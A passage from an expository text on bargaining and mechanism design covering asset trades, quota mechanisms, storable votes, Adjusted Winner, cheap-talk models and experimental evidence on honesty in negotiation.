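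This solution requires shared ownership from the start, and a seller who already owns the whole boat has no reason to give half of it away. Shared ownership is more useful for partnerships that may break up and for rights that a court has not yet assigned. Brams and Mitts mention a proposal by Ian Ayres and Eric Talley to divide legal rights between the parties so that neither knows in advance whether it will be buying or selling.

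### Trading several things at once

Figueroa and Skreta asked when two parties can trade two different assets efficiently without a subsidy. They call the assets complements if the pair is worth more than the sum of its parts, and substitutes if it is worth less. The answer depends on who owns the assets at the start:

| | One party owns both assets | Each party owns one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complements | impossible | possible for some distributions of values |
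| Substitutes | possible for some distributions of values | impossible |

For example, Jack and Jill each own one of a pair of vases. A single vase is worth at most $10 to either of them, but the pair is worth between $30 and $50 to each. They can auction the pair between themselves with a minimum bid of $30, charge the winner the loser's bid, and give each owner $15 from the proceeds. Neither is worse off for giving up a vase, the pair goes to whoever values it more, and the winner's payment covers the money given to the owners. They can return any surplus through payments based on expected effects.

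If Jack owned both vases, Jill would have to buy the pair from him, which is the original problem of one buyer and one seller. When the assets are substitutes and each party owns one, both may claim to be attached to their own, and a second asset adds too little value for either to cover the rents.

The result for a single owner of substitutes applies more narrowly because it relies on cases where a party would be better off with one asset than with both, such as patents with maintenance fees or a business that comes with debts. Figueroa and Skreta acknowledge that it fails if the owner can discard an unwanted asset for free. All their positive results use the weaker standard of truthfulness.

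With one good at a fixed price, a strategy-proof rule can achieve every deal that both traders would accept. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2018), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, proved that this fails when the seller offers M different goods at fixed prices and the buyer wants only one. No strategy-proof rule can then guarantee more than 1/M of the largest gain available at those prices. Picking one good at random and asking both traders whether they want to trade it already guarantees 1/M.

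To see why with two goods, suppose that at the fixed prices the buyer gains only from trading the first good and the seller gains only from trading the second, though neither loses from trading the other good. The buyer could exaggerate its gain until the first good seemed to provide almost all of the total. A rule that guaranteed more than half of the total would then have to pick the first good more than half the time. To keep the buyer honest, it must pick that good just as often when the buyer tells the truth. The same argument for the seller means it must also pick the second good more than half the time, which is impossible.

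The 1/M limit also applies to M units of the same good if the traders can value them in any way. If each additional unit is worth less than the one before, the guarantee improves to 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M), which for ten units is 34% instead of 10%. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim leave open whether payments that vary with the reports, or the weaker standard of truthfulness, would allow a better guarantee. If everyone knows that the value of each good doesn't depend on which other goods are traded, the designer can post a separate price for each good and let the traders accept or refuse each one.

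## Limiting claims across many issues

If a party may call only a fixed share of issues vital, its choice of issues reveals what it values most. Suppose Jack and Jill disagree about two yes-or-no issues. Jack values getting his way at 2 on the first issue and 1 on the second, and Jill's values are the reverse. Each gets 1.5 on average if they toss a coin for each issue, but 2 if Jack decides the first and Jill the second.

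Asking them about one issue at a time won't lead to this deal, because both would always claim a value of 2. But suppose each must call exactly one issue vital. Whoever alone calls an issue vital decides it. Jack's average result is then:

| | Jill calls the first issue vital | Jill calls the second issue vital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jack calls the first issue vital (true) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Jack calls the second issue vital (false) | 1 | 1.5 |

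Jack does better by telling the truth whatever Jill says, and so does she.

### The quota mechanism

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, turned this idea into a general mechanism for many similar issues. It needs no payments and has four steps:

1. The designer picks a target rule, one that would be efficient on a single issue if everyone were honest.
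2. From the known probabilities of each party's values, the designer works out how often each value should occur across all the issues.
3. Each party reports a value for every issue and must use each value exactly that often, to the nearest whole number.
4. The mechanism applies the target rule to each issue separately, as if the reports were true.

For example, suppose Jack and Jill face 100 proposals. Each of them supports or opposes each proposal with a strength of 1 or 2, and all four cases are equally likely. Both must then report strong support, weak support, weak opposition and strong opposition 25 times each. The target rule adopts a proposal if support outweighs opposition and tosses a coin if they are equal.

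With a single proposal, Jack would always claim a strength of 2, because that gets him his way 7/8 of the time and a claim of 1 only 5/8 of the time. With 100 proposals, every false 2 forces him to report a false 1 on another proposal. If he swaps his reports on a proposal of strength 2 and one of strength 1, his expected total from the two falls from 2 × 7/8 + 1 × 5/8 = 2.375 to 2 × 5/8 + 1 × 7/8 = 2.125.

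The general proof also uses swaps. If Jack swaps some of his true values among the issues, he still reports each value as often as before, so Jill's expected result stays the same. If the swap made Jack better off, the designer could have built it into the target rule and helped him without harming her. But no such improvement is possible when the rule is efficient.

As the number of issues grows, the share of wrong decisions in this equilibrium approaches zero, and in every equilibrium each party's average utility approaches what the target rule would give it. A party that reports as truthfully as its quota allows also gets close to its target utility whatever the others do, as long as they don't know its values. This works because the others have to meet their quotas too.

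With three or more parties, Jackson and Sonnenschein add a check for collusion. If a group's reports depend too closely on another party's reports, the mechanism replaces the group's reports with random ones. The most any group can gain by coordinating then shrinks toward zero, whereas two parties can defeat VCG by exaggerating together.

The mechanism can even bring a buyer and a seller close to efficient trade without a subsidy if they have many objects to trade. A seller might by chance have high costs for every object and still have to report low costs for some, so Jackson and Sonnenschein let either trader cancel all the trades after seeing the results. Traders can't cancel only the deals they dislike, because that would bring back the original problem. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined version for this case in which the loss shrinks exponentially as the number of objects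 grows.

A quota works much like a payment, since a strong claim on one issue uses up a claim that the party could have made on another. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) makes this comparison exact by proving that, with enough issues, quotas can approximate the target rules that payments could make truthful on a single issue, and no others. Adding payments to the linked issues doesn't make any more rules achievable.

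### How many issues are enough

Even an honest party usually has to misreport some values, because its true values rarely match the quota exactly. Jackson and Sonnenschein put the share of these forced misreports on the order of 1/√K for K issues, so halving it takes four times as many issues.

Ball and Kattwinkel calculated how many errors to expect at most when the number of issues is limited. In one of their examples, a regulator sets a quota on painkiller prescriptions for a doctor who tends to overprescribe them. With 100 patients and a suitable quota, the doctor gives the wrong treatment to at most five of them on average. For 10,000 patients, the same formula gives an average of at most 50.

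Their version of the mechanism also lets agents report probabilities. Suppose a manager expects four of an employee's ten projects to need an intern. The employee gets a total probability of 4 to spread over the projects. If six projects need an intern, each can have one with probability 2/3. If only three do, those three get interns for certain, and the other seven share the remaining probability of 1.

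A party may tell more lies than its quota forces on it. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, corrected the original theorem on this point. In their example, a party faces three issues, each with the options a, b and c. Its type on each issue is A, B or C, according to which option it likes best, and its quota requires it to report each type once. Suppose its true types are A, A and B. It could meet the quota with one lie by reporting A, C, B. But if an A type values b at 8 and c at 0, and a B type values b at 10 and c at 8, the party prefers to report A, B, C. It then lies twice and gets 8 + 8 on the last two issues instead of 0 + 10.

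Each forced lie can lead to such a chain, and the number of lies in it is at most the number of possible types minus one. The share of lies still approaches zero as issues are added, so the theorem's main conclusion still holds. But a party with many possible values may need many more issues.

In the example with 100 proposals, Jack's quota forces him to lie about 7 times on average. He prefers to tell about 11 smaller lies, such as reporting weak support as strong, rather than report strong opposition as strong support. Most of these lies don't change the outcome. When both parties do this, only about 5 decisions in 100 differ from what honest reports would have produced.

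### When the assumptions fail

The designer must know how often each party holds each value. Suppose Jack feels strongly about half the proposals, but the designer believes he feels strongly about three quarters. Jack can then also claim to feel strongly about half of the proposals that matter less to him. He gains about 0.06 per proposal and Jill loses about 0.09, which leaves her worse off than under ordinary voting with coin tosses for ties. A ruthless agent therefore has a reason to seem passionate before the designer sets the quota, so the designer should not rely on the agent's own account to estimate the frequencies.

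According to Ball and Kattwinkel, if a quota underestimates the need for a drug by one percentage point, only a small share of a large number of patients, less than 2%, get the wrong prescription. Quotas give the best possible guarantee, but Ball and Kattwinkel also proved that no way of linking decisions removes this problem entirely. Even if the designer knows the frequencies to within a narrow range, no single mechanism can approach the same useful target rule for every frequency in that range.

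Each party's values must also be private and independent of the others'. Suppose Jack knows how Jill feels about every proposal. He can report weak feelings wherever she agrees with him, since he will get his way there anyway, and strong feelings wherever she disagrees. His reports still match his quota. He gets about 1.31 per proposal instead of 1.19, while an honest Jill gets 1.00, less than the 1.125 she would get from ordinary voting. The check for collusion could detect that their reports are related, but it couldn't identify which of them adapted to the other.

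If Jack knows only how often Jill reports each value, he can't do this. Quotas therefore don't generally require the parties to have accurate beliefs about each other's preferences. Whatever Jack thinks Jill wants, he knows her reports must match her quota. Ball and Kattwinkel proved that an approximately truthful equilibrium exists for a broad class of such beliefs. This is an advantage over payments based on expected effects, which depend on the parties' beliefs.

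Independence across issues matters too. If Jack cares little about anything on this year's agenda, the quota still makes him claim strong feelings about half of it. He will then overrule Jill on issues that matter to her, even if he is as honest as the rules allow. Such broad indifference becomes very unlikely as the number of independent issues grows, but it may be common when the issues are related.

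Finally, a party's total utility must be the sum of its utilities from the separate issues. Suppose Jack needs two permits and each is worthless without the other, so he has no separate value for each one to report truthfully. He will make strong claims on both if he thinks he can win both, and otherwise save those claims for something else.

### Storing votes for later

When issues come up one at a time, a designer can run the quota mechanism over time. Once a party has used up its quota for a certain value, it can't report that value again. Jackson and Sonnenschein showed that this works if there are enough issues and the parties are patient enough.

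In *Storable Votes*, Casella (2002) proposed a simpler procedure. Committee members can save a vote at one meeting and cast it at a later one, and the majority of votes cast decides each issue. A member who sits out a minor decision has two votes for the next one. Members therefore tend to cast more votes on issues they feel more strongly about, and the designer doesn't have to tell them how often to report each value.

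Storable votes are generally not fully efficient. Casella's analysis suggests that members gain on average from being able to store votes if at least one of these conditions holds: the committee is large enough, members' preferences aren't too polarized, or enough meetings remain. Casella et al. note in *Protecting Minorities in Large Binary Elections* that Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism reaches full efficiency as the number of issues grows, but is much more complex than storable votes.

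The best voting strategy is hard to calculate even with storable votes, but this may not matter much. In the experiments in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006), people cast more votes when they cared more about an issue, though not the equilibrium numbers. The outcomes were still almost as efficient as the theory predicted.

### Why a points budget is not enough

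Another simple way to limit claims is to give each party a fixed number of points to spread over the issues. Hortala-Vallve's *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions* (2007) proved that for any finite number of yes-or-no issues, every strategy-proof rule amounts to such a points budget. Doubling all of a party's values can't change its best report, so the report can show only how much the party values each issue relative to the others.

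He also proved that no strategy-proof rule can both adopt every proposal that everyone supports and take into account how strongly the parties feel. These goals conflict because a party that knows the others share its view on one issue can safely spend its points on other issues.

A rule can avoid this by sometimes rejecting proposals that everyone wants. Under one of Hortala-Vallve's rules, every proposal starts with a 50% chance of passing, and each party can raise or lower these chances as long as the squares of its changes add up to no more than a fixed limit. A party then does best by making its changes proportional to its true values. But if Jack and Jill both value one proposal at 2 and another at 1, the second passes only 72% of the time.

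Most points budgets, including the Adjusted Winner procedure, aren't strategy-proof. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed Adjusted Winner to divide goods between two parties, and people have used it in divorce settlements. Each party spreads 100 points over the items, and each item first goes to the party that gave it more points. A party's total is the number of points it gave to the items it received. If the totals differ, the party with the higher total hands over items or parts of items until they are equal. If both parties report honestly, the division is efficient, both get the same number of points, and neither prefers the other's share, according to *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*.

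Suppose Ann values two items at 75 and 25 and Ben values them at 50 each. If both are honest, Ann first gets the first item, worth 75 to her, and Ben gets the second, worth 50 to him. Ann then gives Ben a fraction p of her item, chosen so that

75(1 − p) = 50 + 50p.

This gives p = 0.2, and both end up with 60 points.

Now suppose Ann knows Ben's values and reports 51 and 49. She still gets the first item, but she now appears to have only one point more than Ben. The equation becomes

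51(1 − p) = 50 + 50p,

so p = 1/101, or about 1%. Ann keeps 99% of an item that is really worth 75 to her, which gives her 74.3 points. Ben gets 50.5. The procedure counts their totals as equal because it believes Ann's report.

Ben can do the same to Ann if he knows her values. But if each lies in the expectation that the other will be honest, the items go to the wrong people:

| Ann reports | Ben reports | Ann's true points | Ben's true points |
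| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75, 25 (honest) | 50, 50 (honest) | 60 | 60 |
| 51, 49 | 50, 50 (honest) | 74.3 | 50.5 |
| 75, 25 (honest) | 74, 26 | 50.3 | 66.4 |
| 51, 49 | 74, 26 | 40 | 40 |

The budget fixes only the total number of points, so it doesn't prevent these lies. A quota could also limit how often Ann reports a nearly even split, but only if she had many similar disputes to settle.

To get almost 75 points, Ann needs to know Ben's report almost exactly. If she reports 51 and 49 but he reports 55 and 45, she loses the first item and ends up with 29 points, while an honest report would have given her 58. If she has only a rough idea of his values, she can lie more cautiously. If she reports 60 and 40, she gets 68 points when Ben reports 50 for the first item and 65 when he reports 55. She gets the first item as long as he gives it fewer than 60 points, and a former spouse may well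 know whether he will.

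## What unverified talk can convey in a negotiation

Most negotiators have no quota, payment rule or mediator. They tell each other what they want, and the listener can't check it. This cheap talk can still convey information, because misleading the listener doesn't always benefit the speaker.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain this with a job applicant, Sally, and a company, Rayco. Rayco could give her a demanding job or an undemanding one. It thinks she is equally likely to have high or low ability, and only she knows which. In their first example, both sides want the job to match her ability, since an able Sally would be bored in the undemanding job and a less able one would struggle in the demanding job. In the second, the demanding job pays better, so she wants it whatever her ability. The payoffs, Sally's first and then Rayco's, are:

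| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First example, high ability | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First example, low ability | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Second example, high ability | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Second example, low ability | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

In the first example, Sally tells the truth and Rayco believes her, because a lie would get her the wrong job. In the second, she says her ability is high even when it is low, so Rayco learns nothing. Rayco then gives her the undemanding job, which earns it 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. If Sally's ability is high, both of them lose, but she can't prove her ability by talking.

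Farrell and Rabin call a statement self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and not when it is false. A listener can apply this test even to a completely ruthless speaker, because it depends only on what the speaker wants.

### Why the parties can always ignore talk

Even in the first example, there is an equilibrium in which talk conveys nothing. If Rayco ignores what Sally says, she has no reason to base her words on her ability. And if her words have nothing to do with her ability, Rayco is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one.

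Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd for listeners to ignore a speaker who has no reason to lie. People who share a language start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

Parties may not disclose everything they could disclose in some equilibrium. Suppose Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Rayco can hire her for a particular task, in which case she gets 2 if it is the right one, or as a manager who chooses the task, in which case she gets 3. Rayco would rather know the right task and hire her for that. There is an equilibrium in which she reveals it before Rayco hires her, but only if Rayco interprets everything she could say, including "I won't tell you," as naming one of the tasks. In practice, Sally would decline to answer, and Rayco would hire her as a manager.

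### Talk between parties with slightly different interests

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a speaker who wants to exaggerate a little can still convey some information, but only in vague terms. In the standard example, Sally's ability t is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Rayco chooses a number for how demanding her job will be. Rayco wants that number to equal t, while Sally wants it to equal t + b, and both sides know her bias b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen number and the number it wants.

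Sally can't convey her exact ability. Her bias is 0.05, so she would add 0.05 to the true number if Rayco took her at her word, and 0.1 if Rayco subtracted 0.05 from every claim.

But suppose she can say only "low", "middle" or "high", and Rayco responds to each word with the midpoint of the range it covers. A small exaggeration is then impossible, and a large one may be worse for her than the truth. In equilibrium, according to *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998), a sender who sends a message in effect says that it likes the response at least as much as any it could get with another message.

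This condition fixes the ranges. If Sally's ability lies exactly at the cut between two ranges, she must be indifferent between the two words. Let the range below the cut have length m and the range above it length n. The lower response is then m/2 below her ability and the upper response n/2 above it. The number she wants is b above it, so indifference requires

m/2 + b = n/2 − b, or n = m + 4b.

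Each range must therefore be longer than the one before by four times the bias. With b = 0.05, the difference is 0.2. Three ranges with lengths L, L + 0.2 and L + 0.4 add up to 1 if L is about 0.13, so the cuts are at about 0.13 and 0.47. Four ranges would add up to more than 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is too long, so Sally can use at most three messages.

Rayco responds to the three words with about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. If Sally's ability is 0.45, she wants a response of 0.50. Truthfully saying "middle" gets a response that is 0.20 too low, and falsely saying "high" gets one that is 0.23 too high, so she tells the truth.

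As the bias grows, Sally can use fewer messages. In general, N messages are possible only if b is less than 1/(2N(N − 1)).

| Sally's bias | Most messages possible | Cuts | Reduction in Rayco's average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

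Claims in the direction of the speaker's bias are the vaguest. With a bias of 0.05, "high" covers more than half of the possible abilities. With a bias of 0.20, only "low" gives Rayco much information, because few applicants would want Rayco to think their ability is low.

The table shows the most informative equilibrium for each bias. With a bias of 0.05, there is also an equilibrium with two messages and a cut at 0.40, as well as the babbling equilibrium.

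The vagueness hurts Sally too. With a bias of 0.05, her average loss is 0.018 in the equilibrium with three messages. If she could commit to telling the truth, it would be 0.0025, the square of her bias.

### When talk can change only the price

The interests of a buyer and a seller of a single object are less aligned than Sally's and Rayco's, because the buyer wants a lower price no matter what the object is worth to them. *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) studies what happens when the two talk first and the seller then posts a price. In one example, the object is worth $100 to 5% of buyers, $50 to 30% and $10 to 65%. It costs the seller $40 with 40% probability and nothing otherwise. Without talk, the seller charges $50 at either cost. On average, the seller makes $11.90 and the buyer gains $2.50.

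The buyer might propose a code in which "A" means the object is worth either $100 or $10, and "B" means it is worth $50. A seller who believes "A" does best to charge $100 if the seller's cost is $40 and $10 if the cost is zero. A seller who believes "B" charges $50. If the buyer keeps to the code, the seller's average profit rises to $15.60 and the buyer's average gain rises to $2.70.

But a buyer who values the object at $50 gains nothing from saying "B". By saying "A", this buyer has a 60% chance of getting the object for $10, for an average gain of $24. The seller expects this lie and ignores the code.

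Suppose a buyer and a seller can exchange messages before the seller posts a price for a single object. The buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent, and each has finitely many possible levels. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser prove that, however many messages the two sides exchange, every equilibrium with talk gives each side the same average gains as some equilibrium in which the messages are meaningless.

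Talk can help when the buyer can say which item it wants instead of how much it would pay. Suppose a dealer has one car, which cost $30 and is equally likely to be red or blue. Half of the buyers would pay $40 for a car in their favorite color and nothing for the other color. The rest would pay $48 for their favorite and $46 for the other. In both groups, half the buyers prefer red and half prefer blue.

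Without talk, the dealer charges $46 and sells only to the second group. If the buyer first names a favorite color and it matches the car, the dealer earns more by charging $40, because both groups will buy at that price. Otherwise the price stays at $46. Talk raises the dealer's average profit from $8 to $9 and the buyer's average gain from $0.50 to $2.

A buyer in the second group who tells the truth gains $8 if the car is their favorite color and nothing if it isn't. If they lie, they gain $2 in the first case and $6 in the second, so they gain $4 on average whether or not they lie. Buyers in the first group gain nothing either way. Telling the truth is therefore an equilibrium, but no buyer would do worse on average by lying.

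### Saying whether you are keen

In *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) considered a buyer and a seller who say whether they are keen to trade before they bid. A trader who claims to be keen can expect a worse price, but the talks are more likely to continue.

A simplified version shows why such a claim can be credible. As in the earlier example of the double auction, the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The two make their announcements at the same time, and both then expect to trade at the following price:

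| | Seller says "keen" | Seller says "not keen" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer says "keen" | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Buyer says "not keen" | 0.4 | no trade |

Traders who would not lose by trading at that price offer it, and the others make an offer that rules out a deal. After two claims of "not keen", the buyer bids 0 and the seller asks 1. Neither can gain by changing its offer, given what the other does.

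In equilibrium, buyers say they are keen if their value is at least 0.7, and sellers if their cost is at most 0.3. A buyer with a value of exactly 0.7 expects the same gain from either message. If this buyer says "keen", there is a 30% chance of meeting a keen seller and gaining 0.2, and a 30% chance of meeting a less keen seller who accepts 0.6, for a gain of 0.1. The average gain is 0.09. If the buyer says "not keen", only keen sellers will trade, but they accept 0.4, so the buyer has a 30% chance of gaining 0.3, which is also 0.09 on average.

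Saying "keen" raises this buyer's chance of a deal from 30% to 60%. Buyers with higher values lose more when a deal falls through, so they prefer to say "keen", while buyers with lower values care more about the price and prefer not to.

A claim to be keen is credible only because the talks may fail without it. If traders who both said "not keen" still expected to trade at a price of 0.5, even a buyer with a value of 1 would expect to gain 0.28 by saying "not keen" and 0.27 by saying "keen", so no buyer would admit to being keen.

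In this equilibrium, the traders trade 27% of the time and gain 0.135 on average. With a posted price of 0.5, they trade 25% of the time and gain 0.125. In the linear equilibrium of the double auction without talk, they trade 28% of the time and gain 0.141, and no buyer or seller does worse than in the equilibrium with talk. Talk therefore helps traders who would otherwise all name 0.5, but not those who would otherwise play the linear equilibrium.

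Talk also changes which deals buyers and sellers make. A buyer with a value of 0.65 and a seller with a cost of 0.35 both say "not keen" and miss a deal they would have made at the posted price. A buyer with a value of 0.75 and a seller with a cost of 0.58 trade at 0.6, although without talk they would not trade at the posted price or in the linear equilibrium.

Some evidence suggests that real sellers make this trade-off between price and the chance of a deal. Backus, Blake and Tadelis found in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* that online items listed at multiples of $100 received lower offers but were more likely to sell.

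The same trade-off arises when bidders talk to a seller who has not yet decided whether to hold an auction. *Pre-auction strategic communication* (Yan, 2026) gives an example in which two bidders have values between 0.5 and 2, and the seller can either hold an auction or take another offer worth 1. In the seller's best equilibrium, each bidder says whether its value is above about 0.85, and the seller holds the auction, with a minimum price of 1, only if both say yes. A bidder with a value below that threshold gains nothing from falsely saying yes, because it would not pay the minimum price.

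The bidders can't say anything more precise, because the seller would use it to set a separate minimum price for each of them. If the seller must set the same minimum for both, the bidders can instead reveal whether their values are above 1.5. In this example, the seller then earns as much as it would if it could commit in advance to any use of their answers. A listener can therefore learn more by giving up some of the ways it could use the information against the speaker.

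### How talk adds equilibria

In the simplified keen/not-keen example, the traders could reach the same deals at the same prices in a double auction without talking. Buyers with values of at least 0.7 would bid 0.6, and those with values between 0.4 and 0.7 would bid 0.4. Sellers with costs up to 0.3 would ask 0.4, and those with costs between 0.3 and 0.6 would ask 0.6.

But a small change produces an outcome that requires talk. Suppose two keen traders expect to deal at 0.55 instead of 0.5, and the other prices stay the same. There is still an equilibrium, in which buyers claim to be keen if their value is above about 0.87 and sellers if theirs is below about 0.39. Without talk, the keen buyer would have to bid 0.6 and the keen seller would have to ask 0.4 to produce the other two prices. If they met, the auction would set the price at the midpoint, 0.5, not the 0.55 they expected.

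Traders can also use talk to choose a price at random. They can agree to each say "odd" or "even" at the same time, then trade at 0.4 if the words match and at 0.6 if they don't. As long as one of them chooses at random, the other can't affect the chance of each price. Without talk, traders who bid separately have no way to pick the same price at random.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1989), in *Pre-play communication in two-person sealed-bid double auctions*, studied talk before this kind of auction. According to Yan, they found that such talk can enlarge the set of equilibria, as did Farrell and Gibbons.

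A larger set of equilibria gives the traders more to disagree about. Both may prefer a deal to none, but the buyer will argue for the equilibria with low prices and the seller for those with high ones. Farrell and Rabin expect people in this position to push for their own favorites rather than settle on a fair coin toss. Rabin found that enough rounds of talk limit the harm this can do. In every plausible equilibrium, each party then expects to do at least as well as in the other's favorite, because a party can always give in and let the other choose.

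### The limit on what talk can achieve

The revelation principle covers conversations too, since every equilibrium with cheap talk is itself an incentive-compatible mechanism, as Farrell and Rabin note. So no amount of talk can take self-interested traders beyond the best mechanism. In the keen/not-keen example, that limit is 9/64, which the linear equilibrium reaches without any talk. (Bargainers who could talk have beaten the limit in experiments, and Farrell and Rabin take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when a lie would pay.)

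Informal talk often achieves less than the best mechanism, partly because there is no mediator. A mediator can ask both parties for their information and promise to pass on part of what one says only if the other's answer makes that useful. Without a mediator, someone has to speak first, and each party may withhold something it would have disclosed if it had known what the other knew.

### "I am honest"

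Suppose a buyer thinks that 30% of sellers are honest. Honest and ruthless sellers both say "I am honest", so a buyer who hears it should still think there is a 30% chance that the seller is honest.

The statement fails the self-signaling test, as "my ability is high" does in Sally's second example, because a ruthless seller also wants the buyer to believe it. Asking "are you sure?" or demanding a longer assurance doesn't help, because a ruthless seller can give any answer an honest one can.

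Attaching different consequences to the labels "honest" and "ruthless" doesn't help either. Different consequences separated keen buyers from reluctant ones because those buyers wanted different things, but an honest seller and a ruthless one can have the same cost and the same preferences over deals. However, if the honest seller also refuses to tell certain lies, a rule can use that refusal to tell the two apart.

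"I am honest" may also be a promise about the reports that a party is going to make. Farrell and Rabin have a second test for statements about plans. A statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. A promise to work hard on a joint project fails in their example:

| | Roberto works hard | Roberto takes it easy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Susan works hard | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
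| Susan takes it easy | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Susan would like Roberto to believe that she will work hard, but whatever he does, she gains 1 by taking it easy. He has the same reason to break any promise he makes to her.

If two parties promise each other honest reports under the Nash solution, each can gain by exaggerating if the other keeps the promise. Under a strategy-proof rule, the promise is unnecessary because neither party can gain by lying.

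## How people report and talk in experiments and markets

In experiments, many people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them, which lets bargainers do better than is theoretically possible for agents who lie whenever it benefits them. Strategy-proof rules don't always get truthful reports, because many people misreport their values even when the truth would serve them best.

### Bargaining with private values

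Most experiments on bargaining with private values use the double auction. The experimenter gives each trader a private value or cost, and so can easily compare the gains that pairs make with the gains they could have made. The usual measure of success is efficiency, the share of the available gains that pairs capture.

Roy Radner and Andrew Schotter reported eight such experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (1989). Their subjects captured a large part of the gains from trade, and their offers roughly followed the linear equilibrium. When values are evenly spread, that equilibrium captures 84% of the gains, which is the theoretical maximum.

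The subjects could have produced this match without reasoning their way to an equilibrium. A buyer who thinks one step ahead in the sense of Crawford bids 2v/3. A buyer who thinks two steps ahead expects asks to start at 1/3 and bids 2v/3 + 1/9. If a quarter of buyers think one step ahead and the rest think two, the average bid is 2v/3 + 1/12, which is the linear equilibrium bid. Possajennikov and Saran (2018) point out this coincidence in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*.

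Traders do better when they can talk before they bid. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) found that communication raised efficiency above the equilibrium limit, especially when the traders met face to face. In *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining with Communication*, McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman (2003) compared face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication, and reported 98% efficiency when traders could communicate.

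Valley and colleagues traced the improvement to pairs who agreed on a single price that reflected both their values. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.6 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 miss a deal in the linear equilibrium. If they talk, they can agree on 0.5 and both submit that price. Neither gains by breaking the agreement, because a buyer who bids 0.49 loses the deal and one who bids 0.51 pays more.

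A trader can still gain by lying before the two agree. If the seller has honestly disclosed a cost of 0.4 and expects to split the difference, a buyer who claims a value of 0.5 gets the object for 0.45. McGinn and colleagues attribute the high efficiency to disclosure and reciprocity between the traders.

This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which applies to traders who care only about their own gain and play an equilibrium. Suppose a seller always asks its true cost in the double auction. A buyer with value v gains v²/4 on average by bidding honestly and v²/3 by bidding 2v/3, so a purely self-interested buyer would underbid and earn a third more. Two traders who both give up this extra gain can make every worthwhile trade, because they don't meet the theorem's assumption of pure self-interest.

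Saran (2009), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining*, assumed that a small share of traders always disclose their values and say they are keen to trade. The other traders then misrepresent their values less, because they don't want to miss deals with the honest ones. Equilibrium efficiency rises above the limit no matter how small the honest share is.

Possajennikov and Saran's own experiment gives a less optimistic picture. The seller's cost was 10 or 70 and the buyer's value was 30 or 90, with equal chances. Since each side has only two possible values, the theorem doesn't apply, and ruthless traders could make every worthwhile trade in equilibrium. Sellers with a cost of 10 and buyers with a value of 30 would all name 30, and the others would all name 70. But the subjects didn't find this equilibrium, even over 40 rounds. In separate sessions, pairs talked face to face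 for three minutes before making their offers, and no pair met twice. They traded more often, but still missed many of the smaller deals:

| Seller's cost | Buyer's value | Available gain | Pairs trading without talk | Pairs trading after talk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90 | 80 | 85% | 94% |
| 70 | 90 | 20 | 55% | 79% |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 44% | 62% |

The pairs who talked captured 88.4% of the available gains. Some traders misstated their value or cost, and some of those pairs failed to reach a deal that both could have accepted.

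People's honesty also depends on how their partner has behaved. In *Trust and Truth*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2009) had anonymous pairs play a prisoner's dilemma, a game like Susan and Roberto's joint project in which each player does better by letting the other down. The same pairs then bargained over an object, each knowing only their own value for it. Communication substantially raised efficiency when both had cooperated in the first game, but had no significant effect when one had defected. People who had cooperated also lied more about their values to a partner who had defected. A ruthless agent that knows this will cooperate in the first game if the second is worth more.

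Talk can even make agreement less likely. In *Communicating Frames in Negotiations*, McGinn and Nöth (2012) review earlier experiments and note that dishonest bargainers sometimes profit, and that bargainers who expect dishonesty reach an impasse more often, especially when they don't meet face to face. In 2014, Eyal Ert, Stephanie Creary and Max Bazerman found that when a seller had an obvious reason to mislead the buyer, communication made buyers more skeptical and more negotiations broke down.

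### Bargaining in real markets

Laboratory subjects usually bargain for small sums and have little time to learn. Online marketplaces provide evidence about people trading their own goods.

For example, sellers can use round prices to show that they are eager to sell. According to Backus and colleagues, listings with round prices draw offers 8% to 12% lower but are 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Suppose a seller has a 50% chance of selling at $100 with a precise listing price and a 60% chance of selling at $90 with a round one. The round price raises the average gain from $40 to $42 for a seller who values the item at $20, but lowers it from $20 to $18 for one who values it at $60. Only sellers who value the item at less than $40 should choose the round price, so buyers can reasonably take it as a sign of eagerness. House sales show a similar pattern.

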